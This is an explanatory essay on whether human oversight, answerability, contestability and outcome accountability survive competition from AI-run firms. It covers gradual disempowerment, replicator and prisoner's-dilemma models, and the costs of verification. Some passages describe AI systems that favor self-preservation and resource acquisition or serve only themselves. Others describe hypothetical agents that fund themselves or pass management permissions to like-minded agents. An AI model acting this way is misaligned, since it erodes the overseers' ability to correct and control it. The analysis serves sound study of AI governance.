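# Whether Standards of Human Control Survive Competition from AI-Run Organizations

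## The four standards and what it means for one to survive competition

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or unit in which AI systems make most operating decisions without routine human approval. In a human-directed organization, people make or approve the decisions that matter, whatever tools they use. Law and custom developed around human-directed organizations, so they are based on the assumption that a person decided to refuse a loan or dismiss an employee, and that a court could question that person. AI agents, which pursue goals by acting over many steps instead of only answering questions, make that assumption less reliable.

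People have proposed four standards for keeping AI-run organizations in check: humans should control what the organization does, someone should answer for it, those affected should be able to contest it, or someone should pay for the bad results. The usual route to control is human oversight, meaning any arrangement by which people watch, approve, correct or stop what AI systems do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

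Meeting a standard costs money, though, and a firm that drops one may undercut a firm that keeps it. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people step by step, argue that such competition removes human oversight. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which standard is meant and what counts as its survival.

### From human-directed to AI-run

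American courts that use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again, sit near the human-directed end because a judge must still make each decision. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, classes COMPAS as a decision support system, along with VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk of repeated gender-based violence. Such a program can strongly influence the outcome, and a judge who adopted every estimate without thought would be directing very little.

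Steve, a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses, is near the other end. The San Francisco startup Skyfall AI bought the businesses and announced the system in November 2026. Before Steve acts, software compares the proposed action with rules, some set by the owner and some learned over time. It checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers, then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. In the company's illustration, an owner might let refunds of up to $30 go through automatically and hold larger ones for approval. The owner also sets the goals and makes the most important decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business had more than doubled its monthly revenue, another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was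 too new to judge.

The refund limit shows why "AI-run" is a matter of degree. Raising it from $30 to $300 moves the business toward the AI-run end, though nobody has lost a job and no rule has disappeared. Counting automatic decisions can also mislead, because some decisions matter far more than others. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI system called Luna picked the stock, set prices and hours, and hired the staff, but it was only partly responsible for the decision to dismiss a worker in August 2026. The worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. As Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. People at Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop and the workers' formal employer, told Luna to search its records for the policy and assess the worker again. Luna recommended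 dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Organizations with no human in charge are still hypothetical. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) discusses AI systems that would pay for and extend their own operation without people, but notes that today's agents typically run on computing power and tools provided by a human operator. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes hypothetical corporations in which AI agents hold the management permissions and cautiously pass them to other agents with matching goals. These cases are a hard test for any standard that assumes an owner.

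### Control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a philosophical account of moral responsibility that holds people responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They turned each of these two criteria into a condition on a system made up of people and machines.

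The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system's behavior would have changed to match if the reasons or the facts had been different. A system can do well in familiar cases and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

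Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if an engineer understands the system and a manager elsewhere accepts the blame.

Neither condition requires a person to approve individual acts. A worker who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls nothing that matters, while a person far removed from the act may control it well. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts the tracking condition with classical engineering, which focuses on the causal, operational link between controller and machine. The tracking condition mainly concerns whether the system's behavior varies with its controllers'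 reasons.

This makes the account easier to apply to an organization than its military origins suggest. Kozlovski points out that a "system" in this framework already includes the technology's social and institutional setting, so the system could be a whole insurance company, with its claims software, staff, procedures and owners. Suppose that after a flood the management decides that claims from the damaged towns deserve the benefit of the doubt. If the company is under control, it starts paying more of those claims. If it keeps refusing them because its software was trained on claims from dry years, tracking has failed. The snow problem also applies to organizations. Software might catch fraud well by flagging claims filed at night, but it would wrongly flag honest people who work night shifts once they started to file.

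Organizations act over months and years, so the reasons that matter most to them tend to be broad. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which bear closely on a single act (send this draft now), from distal ones, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. A business run by AI could respect a $30 limit on every refund and still frustrate its owner's wish to treat customers fairly. Baum and colleagues propose setting the rules, values and constraints before the agent starts, along with the conditions under which it must call in a human, then inspecting the logs afterwards and revising as needed. Good managers delegate in much the same way, by setting goals and limits, staying out of the work, and judging the results. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters and correct a misreading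 in conversation, but there is no guarantee that a conversation with an AI agent changes what underlies its behavior.

An AI-run organization is one that operates without routine approval. Tracking and tracing do not require such approval, so an AI-run organization can, in principle, meet the standard of control.

Tracing is probably the harder condition for an organization, because knowledge and responsibility tend to be in different departments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same thing happens in an ordinary corporate purchase, with a software supplier in place of the programmers and a claims manager in place of the commanders. Steve makes tracing harder still by revising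 its own code and instructions, within the owner's rules, so an owner who understood the business in September may not understand it in November.

Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful human control over that weapon. They also require the system to track human reasons but leave open whose. An insurer whose software faithfully follows the owners' wish to pay out less is under control, even if the software gives no weight to the claimants' reasons.

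*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds this relativity into a rival definition. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it always requires asking who has control and at what level. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. The definition suits firms and governments well, but under it an investor who reliably gets the return she wants from an AI-run fund has control even if no living person understands how the fund earns the money. Tracing rules that case out, so it is still needed if the worry is that nobody will be responsible any more.

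### Answerability, contestability and outcome accountability

Answerability is the standard that an identifiable party must give reasons for a decision and respond to questions about it. Kozlovski illustrates it with Herbert, a personnel executive who interviews and ranks job candidates, rejects one, and then faces a discrimination complaint. Calling Herbert answerable means that he is the one in a position to explain the choice, not that he deserves blame. To meet the standard, an organization has to name the party in advance, keep a record of the actual grounds for its decision, and reply when people ask. Opaque software makes that record harder to keep. If Herbert rejected the candidate because he followed a hiring program's recommendation, he can report the recommendation but perhaps not the grounds for it. Baum and colleagues defend a demanding version called strict moral answerability,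 in which whoever set the agent's rules owes an explanation regardless of fault, because that person had the earlier opportunity to take precautions.

Contestability is the standard that people affected by a decision can challenge it and have it changed. The organization must tell them that it has made a decision about them and give them an affordable way to object. Whoever hears the objection must have the power to reverse the decision while reversal still helps. A complaints desk that can only apologize doesn't meet this standard. The reviewer might be an AI, since the definition doesn't require a human.

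Outcome accountability is the standard that someone bears the losses from bad results, however the decision was made. The person harmed bears them by default, so the standard matters only if the losses shift to the organization, its owners or its insurers. This requires the organization to have enough money to pay and a court or regulator to be able to make it pay. Nobody needs to know how the decision was made. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Philosophers often use "accountability" to mean being a fit target for blame or sanctions, but a firm can satisfy outcome accountability when nobody is to blame.

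### One refused claim

Suppose an insurer mistakenly refuses a household's $20,000 claim for water damage. The company could meet any one of the four standards in this case and fail the other three.

A home insurer could meet the standard of control and none of the other three. Its claims director has told the software to read the exclusion for slow leaks as widely as possible. She knows how the software applies that instruction and that she is responsible for the refusals, and if she changed her mind, the software would pay the claims. A household whose claim is refused gets a one-line refusal with no reasons and no appeal, and local law gives it no remedy.

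Or the company might offer only answerability. The software links certain postcodes to doubtful claims, which management neither wanted nor knew about. After the refusal, a named officer goes through the logs, tells the household exactly which factors counted, and answers all its questions. But the decision is final, and the mistake costs the insurer nothing.

With contestability alone, the household uploads a plumber's report and a second AI system overturns the refusal. No person understands either system, and nobody explains the refusal or the reversal. The household has meanwhile spent two months in a hotel and has to pay that bill itself.

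The insurer could meet the standard of outcome accountability alone if a regulator audited a sample of its refusals every year and made it compensate the households it wronged and pay a penalty on top. The household would get a check, but the refusal would still stand in the company's files, the household would have had no part in the process, and nobody at the company would understand the software or be able to say what went wrong.

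The standards are harder to separate in practice than in these stories, and losing one may weaken another. A household that does not know why the insurer refused its claim has little to rebut, and a court that cannot find the cause of a loss will struggle to decide who should pay for it.

### Three senses of survival

A standard survives *on paper* if the rule remains in a statute or a company's own policy. It survives *in effect* if following the rule still achieves its purpose. It survives *in share* if the organizations that meet it keep a large share of activity, measured by sales or decisions, for example. A standard can survive in one of these senses but not another.

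A law might require a human to approve every refused claim, and an insurer might comply by having one employee approve 900 refusals in an eight-hour day, or roughly one every half minute. The standard of control would survive on paper but have hardly any effect. This is nominal compliance, which means keeping a standard's procedure while losing its intended effect. Because this can happen, a published policy is evidence that a standard survives on paper, but of little else. Palantir, the data-analysis company, states in a passage reproduced in *Unmitigated?* (2026) that AI is most effective and most defensible when it assists human decision making and does not replace it. This is a clear commitment to a standard, but it doesn't show how Palantir's customers make their decisions.

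A standard can also keep its full effect where it applies while it covers a shrinking share of the market. If one country enforces human control strictly, every insurer there may truly meet the standard while AI-run rivals abroad take their customers.

Share can hold up without any rule. Human-directed cafés still sell nearly all the coffee because AI-run cafés are not yet very good. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the AI model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Andon Market has not made a profit either. A share that depends on weak competition could disappear quickly once the competition improves, even if no law is repealed.

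The household with the wet floor cares about effect, which is the hardest of these to observe. Anyone can read a statute, and statisticians can estimate a market share, but to find out whether the approver reads the files, someone has to watch the approver work. "A large share" also has no natural threshold. If a tenth of the insurance market still meets a standard, the standard has not died out, but customers in the other nine tenths are served by insurers that don't meet it.

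### Durable and desirable

Which standard would last and which is best are separate questions. The first depends on incentives, enforcement and technology, and the second on what organizations owe to the people they affect. A standard may last because it requires very little, even if claimants deserve a more fragile one.

Durability still matters to the choice, because a weaker standard that lasts can prevent more harm in total than a stronger one that doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that an insurer would wrongly refuse 100 claims a year without any standard. Control would prevent 90 of those refusals a year, but competition would make it ineffective after three years. Outcome accountability would prevent only 50 a year but would last for twenty years. Control would then prevent 270 wrongful refusals in all, and outcome accountability 1,000. A legislator who could have only one would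 do better with outcome accountability, unless the first few years matter most or there is an affordable way to keep control effective for longer. A standard that has stopped working may also do harm, because customers and regulators continue to trust an approval that no longer means anything.

Whether a standard can last always depends on conditions, and legislators can change some of them, such as the penalty for cheating or the terms on which foreign rivals may sell. If a standard would fail in an unregulated market, that is a reason to support it or find a substitute, but it is not evidence that the standard was not worth having.

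## The argument that competition selects against human oversight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that human oversight would not survive competition. Earlier writing about catastrophic risk from AI mostly concerned people misusing a system or a system suddenly seizing power. The paper describes how humans could lose influence without either happening. In its scenario, every AI system could do what its owner asked. Owners, managers and officials would each have sound reasons to hand over one more decision, and people would eventually lose control of the economy and the state.

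### The argument step by step

With oversight at its center, the argument has six premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI removes much of this need by doing the same work better or more cheaply.
3. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that let AI systems decide, so decisions pass to AI even where managers would rather keep them.
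4. The firms that gain from this use their wealth to influence law and public opinion.
5. The rules that might have protected oversight grow weaker, and states that no longer depend on their citizens have less reason to defend those rules.
6. Human influence declines in the economy, the culture and the state at the same time, until people cannot win it back.

People influence institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think that most of their influence comes without any effort, because firms and states cannot function without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labor's share of national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. A coffee company can therefore serve people well without caring about anyone's welfare, since it has to pay its workers and please its customers.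 If AI did the work, wages would no longer reach most households, and companies would have less reason to produce what those households want.

For states, the nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets more of its revenue from oil or similar sources than from taxes. Such states can be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes on AI profits. The precedent is suggestive at best, because Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can therefore outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped create them, at least for some decades.

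The third premise introduces competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insisted on checking those decisions closely would then fall behind, perhaps until it could no longer compete. Regulation adds to the pressure because minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes make human labor more expensive, while AI systems faced few equivalent costs when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. Expectations also matter, because an insurer that expects software to handle its claims in five years has little reason to train claims adjusters now, and once the software arrives, few people will know enough to check it.

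Kulveit and colleagues base their claim that strict oversight is a disadvantage on what they expect AI to become able to do, and they don't estimate how large the disadvantage is. Whether dropping review raises profit depends on the task and on who pays for the mistakes. Every later step in the argument depends on the premise that oversight is a disadvantage, which is plausible for some businesses and doubtful for others.

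The general idea appeared earlier, in a thought experiment from the 2010s. A company that makes car batteries replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software, one profitable step at a time. An automated fund then buys the company, which starts selling its batteries to other automated companies. The business no longer serves a human purpose, even though nobody has seized control of it. The thought experiment also includes a reason to doubt this outcome. People founded and financed the first companies, so a chain of firms that supply other firms should still lead back to human customers and shareholders, unless a closed loop forms by accident.

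Dan Hendrycks connected natural selection with AI risk in 2023. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), he examined how competition among AI developers can favor systems that tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Selection acts on the AI systems in his version of the argument but on firms in the third premise of Kulveit and colleagues, where a firm could use AI systems to outgrow its rivals even if those systems had no tendency to preserve themselves.

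### What selection requires

Competition selects against human oversight when organizations with less oversight outcompete those with more and grow at their expense. This can happen only if organizations differ in how much they oversee their AI systems, and if those differences last and affect how fast the organizations grow.

High costs alone are therefore not enough for competition to select against human oversight. If a law made every insurer in a country pay for the same amount of human review, and foreign insurers could not sell there, no insurer would lose customers to a less careful one, even if review were very expensive. The standard would survive, though premiums would rise.

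Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, relates a trait to growth with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes in a population. For competition between firms, the change in the trait's average, multiplied by the average growth factor, equals the covariance between the firms' growth and the trait. Harré applies this to organizational performance. If the trait is oversight instead, average oversight falls when closely overseen firms tend to grow more slowly, and stays the same when growth and oversight are unrelated.

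A second term in the equation covers change inside firms. A department that works without review may get through more cases and so receive more of the company's budget. AI agents that bring in more profit may likewise receive more of the company's work. Oversight could then decline in every firm in an industry even if no firm gained on another.

Harré, like many evolutionary economists, treats a firm's routines as the equivalent of genes. Routines store what the firm knows about how to operate, and they can last for years after the people who designed them have left. Unlike genes, they also spread when one organization learns from another.

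The conditions hold only in part today. Firms differ in how much they let software decide, but it is unclear how long these differences last, because an owner can raise the limit for automatic refunds in an afternoon and lower it a week later. The link to growth is also unclear, because the results from a handful of small AI-run businesses are too few and too mixed to show whether selection favors such firms. If anything, the losses at Andon Market and the Stockholm café suggest that selection still disfavors them in some trades.

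### Bankruptcy, capital and imitation

The simplest way competition selects against human oversight is through bankruptcy. A firm that pays for human review has higher costs or slower service, loses money, and closes. This is usually slow, because established firms have savings, loyal customers, and lenders who would rather renegotiate than write off a loan. It also affects firms with thin margins first, whether or not oversight is the reason their margins are thin.

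Investors can shift activity toward AI-run firms before any overseen firm fails. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, and they expect investors to prefer businesses that can expand this way. An overseen firm might stay profitable but still lose its place in the market because it cannot raise the money to open a second office. Investors also act on expectations, so capital may move toward AI-run firms before those firms have shown they are better.

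Oversight can also decline through imitation, without any firm failing or going without capital. The managers of an overseen firm see a rival cut its review team and do the same. Bankruptcy counts and investment data would not show this change, because it is in how surviving firms make their decisions. Government subsidies that rescued overseen firms would not stop it either, unless they required the firms to keep their oversight.

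### A model with two types of firm

The replicator model, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, shows how fast such a process would go. In this model, a type gains share whenever it grows faster than the average. Let x be the share of all activity in overseen firms, and suppose these firms grow by a factor a each year and all other firms by a factor b. The odds x/(1 − x) are then multiplied by a/b each year.

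Suppose that overseen firms hold 90% of activity and grow by 5% a year while the others grow by 15%. The ratio of overseen to other activity starts at 9 to 1 and falls each year to 1.05/1.15, or about 91.3%, of its previous value. Overseen firms still hold about 78% of activity after 10 years and about 48% after 25.

Overseen firms don't have to shrink to lose their majority. Over the 25 years they more than triple in size, but they lose it because the other firms become 33 times as large. Kulveit and colleagues call the corresponding outcome for people relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than before while they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In a market of fixed size, the same ratio of growth factors would instead make overseen firms shrink by about 1% in the first year while their rivals grew by between 8% and 9%.

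The result depends heavily on the growth gap, which nobody has measured. If overseen firms grew 5% a year and the others grew 6%, overseen firms would keep their majority for about 230 years. The starting share matters less. With the gap back at 10 points, overseen firms that began with 99% of activity would lose their majority after about 50 years, roughly twice as long as if they had begun with 90%.

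Lo and Zhao derive the same rule for a population of AI systems subject to random shocks. The logarithm of the ratio between two types changes, on average, at a rate equal to the difference in their long-run growth rates. The effect of luck on the ratio grows only with the square root of time, so the trend eventually dominates, but luck can hide it for a long time. Ten years in which careful firms did well would be weak evidence for or against a gap of one percentage point in growth rates.

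Imitation can be much faster, because a company can remove an approval step by changing a setting, while a small rival needs years to find the capital, staff and customers to replace that company. Suppose that each overseen firm also looks at one rival a year, chosen at random with probability proportional to size, and that if the rival works without oversight, the firm copies it half the time. Only about one overseen firm in twenty switches in the first year, since most rivals are still overseen. But each switch makes the remaining firms more likely to look at a rival without oversight, and overseen firms lose their majority in the fifth year instead of the twenty-fifth.

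When a practice spreads by imitation, its spread is also weaker evidence that it is profitable. Managers copy what they can see, and they may see a rival's share price rise for an unrelated reason after it dismisses its reviewers. An unprofitable cut could spread through an industry this way before losses exposed the mistake. Imitation can bring oversight back just as quickly, for example after a competitor's unreviewed software causes a costly scandal.

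### Why people might stop checking

Two formal models from 2026 address whether people would keep checking AI systems when checking requires resources. Neither is a model of firms, so they apply to the argument only by analogy.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a prisoner's dilemma among individual users, who can either verify an AI system's work when it matters or accept it with little scrutiny. Suppose two consultants use AI to write reports. If both check them, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one checks, the other delivers more reports in less time and gets 4, while the careful one gets 1. If neither checks, clients come to trust such reports less, and each consultant gets 2. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

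The numbers here are only an example. Any numbers ranked in the same order give the same result, but Hila assumes that order without deriving it. The model therefore shows that if competition puts people who check at a disadvantage, sensible people will stop checking, even though all of them would prefer a world in which everyone checked. It cannot show that competition has this effect.

Repetition can change the outcome. Hila recalls Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma many times. A strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move did well, but using it requires knowing what the other player did. A client can't easily tell a checked report from an unchecked one, and a consultant who has stopped checking can still claim to be careful. So cooperation is more likely where checking leaves a trace that others can inspect.

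Hila describes a second mechanism, delegation lock-in, which resembles the way people become tied to a popular software platform. A user's benefit is the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, plus a bonus that grows with the number of other people who work the same way. If a user halves the effort and quality falls by 40%, the ratio of quality to effort still rises by a fifth. As more people delegate, careful users fall behind and start delegating too. Past some point, quality declines for everybody because errors spread and people lose the skill to notice them. Hila thinks lock-in may then become unstable, as undetected errors accumulate and buyers can no longer tell good work from bad.

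The two mechanisms call for different remedies, though Hila partly conflates them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person gains by defecting no matter how many others cooperate, so a penalty or reward has to stay in place permanently. Lock-in depends on how many others make the same choice, so if enough members of an industry returned to verification at the same time, the bonus for doing what others do would help keep them there.

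Hila considers two better outcomes possible. A lasting minority of people who care about accuracy or understanding might keep delegation from taking over completely. Or organizations and regulators might preserve verification by enforcing it through audits, disclosure rules and penalties, which change the payoffs.

Lo and Zhao ask how much independence from AI humans would keep under natural selection. In their model, people can keep the ability to manage without AI, which slows their growth in normal times, or rely on AI and grow faster. Occasionally the AI systems fail, and then only the independent people reproduce. A population with no independence would die out at the first failure, while a completely independent one would give up growth for protection it seldom needs.

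Suppose a fraction f of the population stays independent, and independence reduces those members' growth by a fraction c. The population then grows by a factor of 1 − cf in a normal generation and f(1 − c) in a generation with a failure. If failures occur with probability p, long-run growth is highest at f = p/c, or at f = 1 if p/c is greater than 1. With a 6% chance of failure and a 30% reduction in growth, long-run growth is highest when a fifth of the population is independent.

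If only a fifth of the population stays independent, that may be too few to maintain human control. Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to restrict misbehaving AI systems grows with the share of people who are independent. With their illustrative numbers, at least 40% must be independent before an AI system that complies does better than one that serves only itself. That is twice the share that selection would preserve. In their model, the shortage grows as AI becomes more reliable, even though nobody decides to give up control. With a 3% chance of AI failure, only a tenth of the population would stay independent.

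The analogy with firms is fairly natural. An insurer might keep some adjusters who can settle claims without the software, and it would keep fewer of them the less often the software failed. But the model concerns human reproduction over generations of 25 to 30 years, and Lo and Zhao say they leave out selection through the organizations that develop and deploy AI. Unlike a process of selection, directors can plan for a failure that has never happened. They may also expect the government to rescue the firm, in which case they would keep fewer adjusters than the formula suggests.

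Another of Lo and Zhao's results is more encouraging for oversight. Some people in their model find out which AI systems behave well and help those systems recover from failures. If everyone benefits equally, these careful people die out, however many there were at the start, because only they put in the effort. They can survive if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only above a critical number, because a few of them have no effect on which AI systems spread. Similarly, an insurer's careful review of claims could last if customers recognized it and paid for it, but probably not if they credited the whole industry with the improvement.

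### From lost market share to weaker rules

A law requiring every firm to keep human oversight could stop competition from selecting against it. The fourth and fifth premises give reasons such laws might not hold. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. AI companies already have reason to oppose some regulation to protect future profits. As AI-run firms grew, they would have more money for lobbying and advertising, and more workers, suppliers and pension funds would depend on their success. Governments competing for companies or military advantage would have further reasons to relax the rules.

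Suppose firms without human oversight would grow 10 percentage points faster than overseen firms if there were no rules. Enforcement cuts their growth by 12 points when overseen firms have the whole market. This effect shrinks in proportion to overseen firms' market share, because they lose political influence as their share falls. At a share of 90%, enforcement cuts the other firms' growth by 10.8 points, which is more than their advantage, so overseen firms gain share. At 80%, it cuts their growth by only 9.6 points, so overseen firms lose share, which weakens enforcement further. The tipping point in this example is about 83%.

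This kind of feedback can therefore preserve a rule as well as destroy it. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe how it destroys one. But if a government acted while firms with human oversight still dominated, those firms would be strong allies in keeping the rule, because they would lose from its repeal. If the government waited ten years, it might fail even with the same law and public support.

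Other remedies may create new weaknesses. If AI made most people unemployed, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer need their taxes and so would have less reason to treat them well. This is a serious objection to relying on redistribution alone, though it doesn't show that people would be better off without redistribution.

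The effects of weaker rules may also take a long time to appear. In simulations, Lo and Zhao first restricted AI systems that served only themselves, then lifted the restrictions. For the first human generation afterward, the average share of behavior that benefited people stayed at 87% or more, even though in one of the three cases it was falling toward 20%. A legislator who relaxed a rule and saw no harm for several years could easily conclude that the rule had never been necessary.

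### Resistance and divergence

The philosopher Petr Jedlička gives the most detailed criticism of the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, with people doing very little as their influence disappears. Historically, people harmed by new technologies have organized and sometimes turned violent. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have gone on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were.

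Jedlička also argues that early decisions can bind an industry for generations, as when a British law of 1846 set the width of railway track. A rule requiring human approval might become just as hard to remove if companies built their software, contracts and insurance around it. Countries also govern AI differently. The European Union has stricter laws than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter political control over the technology. Jedlička therefore expects the world to branch into several paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global and permanent loss of human influence.

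The criticism identifies a real gap, but it is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it. They argue that pressure in one part of society weakens the defenses in others. A strike, for instance, is much less effective when the employer can give the strikers' work to AI. The machine breakers are also an awkward example for Jedlička, who acknowledges that their direct effect was often short-lived.

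Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them. If unrest comes after twenty years, companies may already have dismissed the people who knew how to check the software, and the law may have adapted to their absence. Defenders of the critique can answer that resistance doesn't have to win everywhere. A strike that wins a requirement for human approval in one industry's contracts preserves the standard in that industry, and a country that excludes AI-run firms preserves it within its borders. How long such protection lasts would depend on whether the industry or country could keep out cheaper products from elsewhere.

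### Market power and slow change

Selection is weak where customers cannot easily leave. A hospital with no competitor nearby can pay for careful review or drop it without losing patients, so the growth gap in the replicator model is close to zero, and even a gap of one point would take centuries to matter. Market power leaves the decision to managers, who may care about safety or may prefer to cut costs. If they drop review, patients who want a more carefully run hospital have no other one nearby.

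Imitation may also be slow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. Hospitals and airlines are unlikely to copy a rival's software after watching it for one year, so the copying rate in the earlier example would be far too high for them. These are also fields where people care most about human control. The argument applies much less to refunds, advertising or stock orders, where mistakes cost little and are easy to reverse. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, oversight would probably disappear first from a very large number of small decisions.

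Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend this view to society. They accept that AI will be transformative but hold that how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will. Companies have to redesign jobs, sign new contracts, satisfy regulators and learn whom to trust. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. On this account, governments have time to write rules and correct them before competition removes much oversight.

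Supporters of the disempowerment argument have a strong reply, because human approval is one of the things that slow organizations down. If people are the bottleneck, a firm can gain by removing them, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues predict. A new company can also avoid much of the slow work of reorganizing by starting with AI systems and hardly any staff. Even a slow process can reach the same end. If overseen firms grew at 5% a year and firms without oversight grew at 7%, overseen firms would keep their majority for over a century, but they would lose share the whole time.

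The reply is weaker against bottlenecks outside the firm. A company can dismiss its own reviewers, but it cannot force customers to trust it, banks to lend to it or regulators to license it. Some of these outsiders may deal only with firms that have human oversight, and an AI-run firm would then grow more slowly because it lacked it. The growth gap could also change over a long delay, for example if courts begin to make firms pay for their software's mistakes. Projecting today's gap over a hundred years would therefore tell us little, even if we knew its size.

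Better data could settle part of the disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. Those figures would show whether oversight was declining. To find out whether competition was the cause, researchers would also need to compare firms in the same industry that differ in how much they oversee their AI systems, and see which grow faster, attract more capital and are copied more by other firms.

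## When dropping human review makes an organization more profitable

Kulveit and colleagues expect a firm that checks its AI systems closely to fall behind one that does not. Firms usually check through human review, in which a person looks at a decision and can correct it. A firm that drops review saves the reviewers' wages and acts faster, but it also makes more mistakes if the reviewers were competent. Review is therefore a handicap only when the savings exceed the firm's own share of the cost of those mistakes. A simple calculation often shows whether they do.

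### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the economy as a range of tasks, each with two costs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have an AI system do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what it costs a person to check that the work is right. It is much harder to reduce because it depends on human time:

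cost to verify = reviewer's wage × feedback time ÷ reviewer's experience

Feedback time is how long the true result takes to appear. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while a startup investor may wait years. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often foresee the result. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs five minutes per case, so each check costs $5. A colleague with twice the experience would need half the time, so at the same wage her checks would cost $2.50 each. But if experts like her are scarce and she costs $180 an hour, each check costs $7.50. Catalini and colleagues call this rise in cost a "verification cost disease".

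In the model, a firm automates a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage. The firm can afford to verify the result if the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for one. These two tests sort work into four zones. For an insurer, reading the total on a plumber's invoice is cheap to automate and cheap to check, so it belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. Pricing a thirty-year policy may be just as cheap to automate, but it belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone because nobody will know for decades whether the price was right. Repairing a flooded floor is hard to automate but easy to inspect, which puts it in the Human Artisan Zone. Choosing which country to expand into is hard to automate and hard to check, so it belongs in the Pure Tacit Zone.

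Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are worth automating minus the share that people can afford to check. They acknowledge that this measure can understate the risk. If 60 out of 100 tasks are worth automating and 50 are affordable to check, but only 30 are both, the gap is 10 tasks even though 30 could run unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because computing power grows much faster than the supply of skilled reviewers, which may shrink as AI takes over the junior work that trains them.

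A firm that automates a task in the Runaway Risk Zone gets the full saving in wages immediately. If the software makes a harmful mistake, the firm may pay for only part of the harm, perhaps years later. Deploying the software unchecked is then rational for the firm even if it leaves society as a whole worse off. Catalini and colleagues compare the harm the firm doesn't pay for to pollution, though faulty work is harder to spot than smoke because it can look just like good work. They suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread widely because users could check the output in seconds. The work of agents that spend days on a task can't be checked that quickly, but firms are under no less pressure to deploy them.

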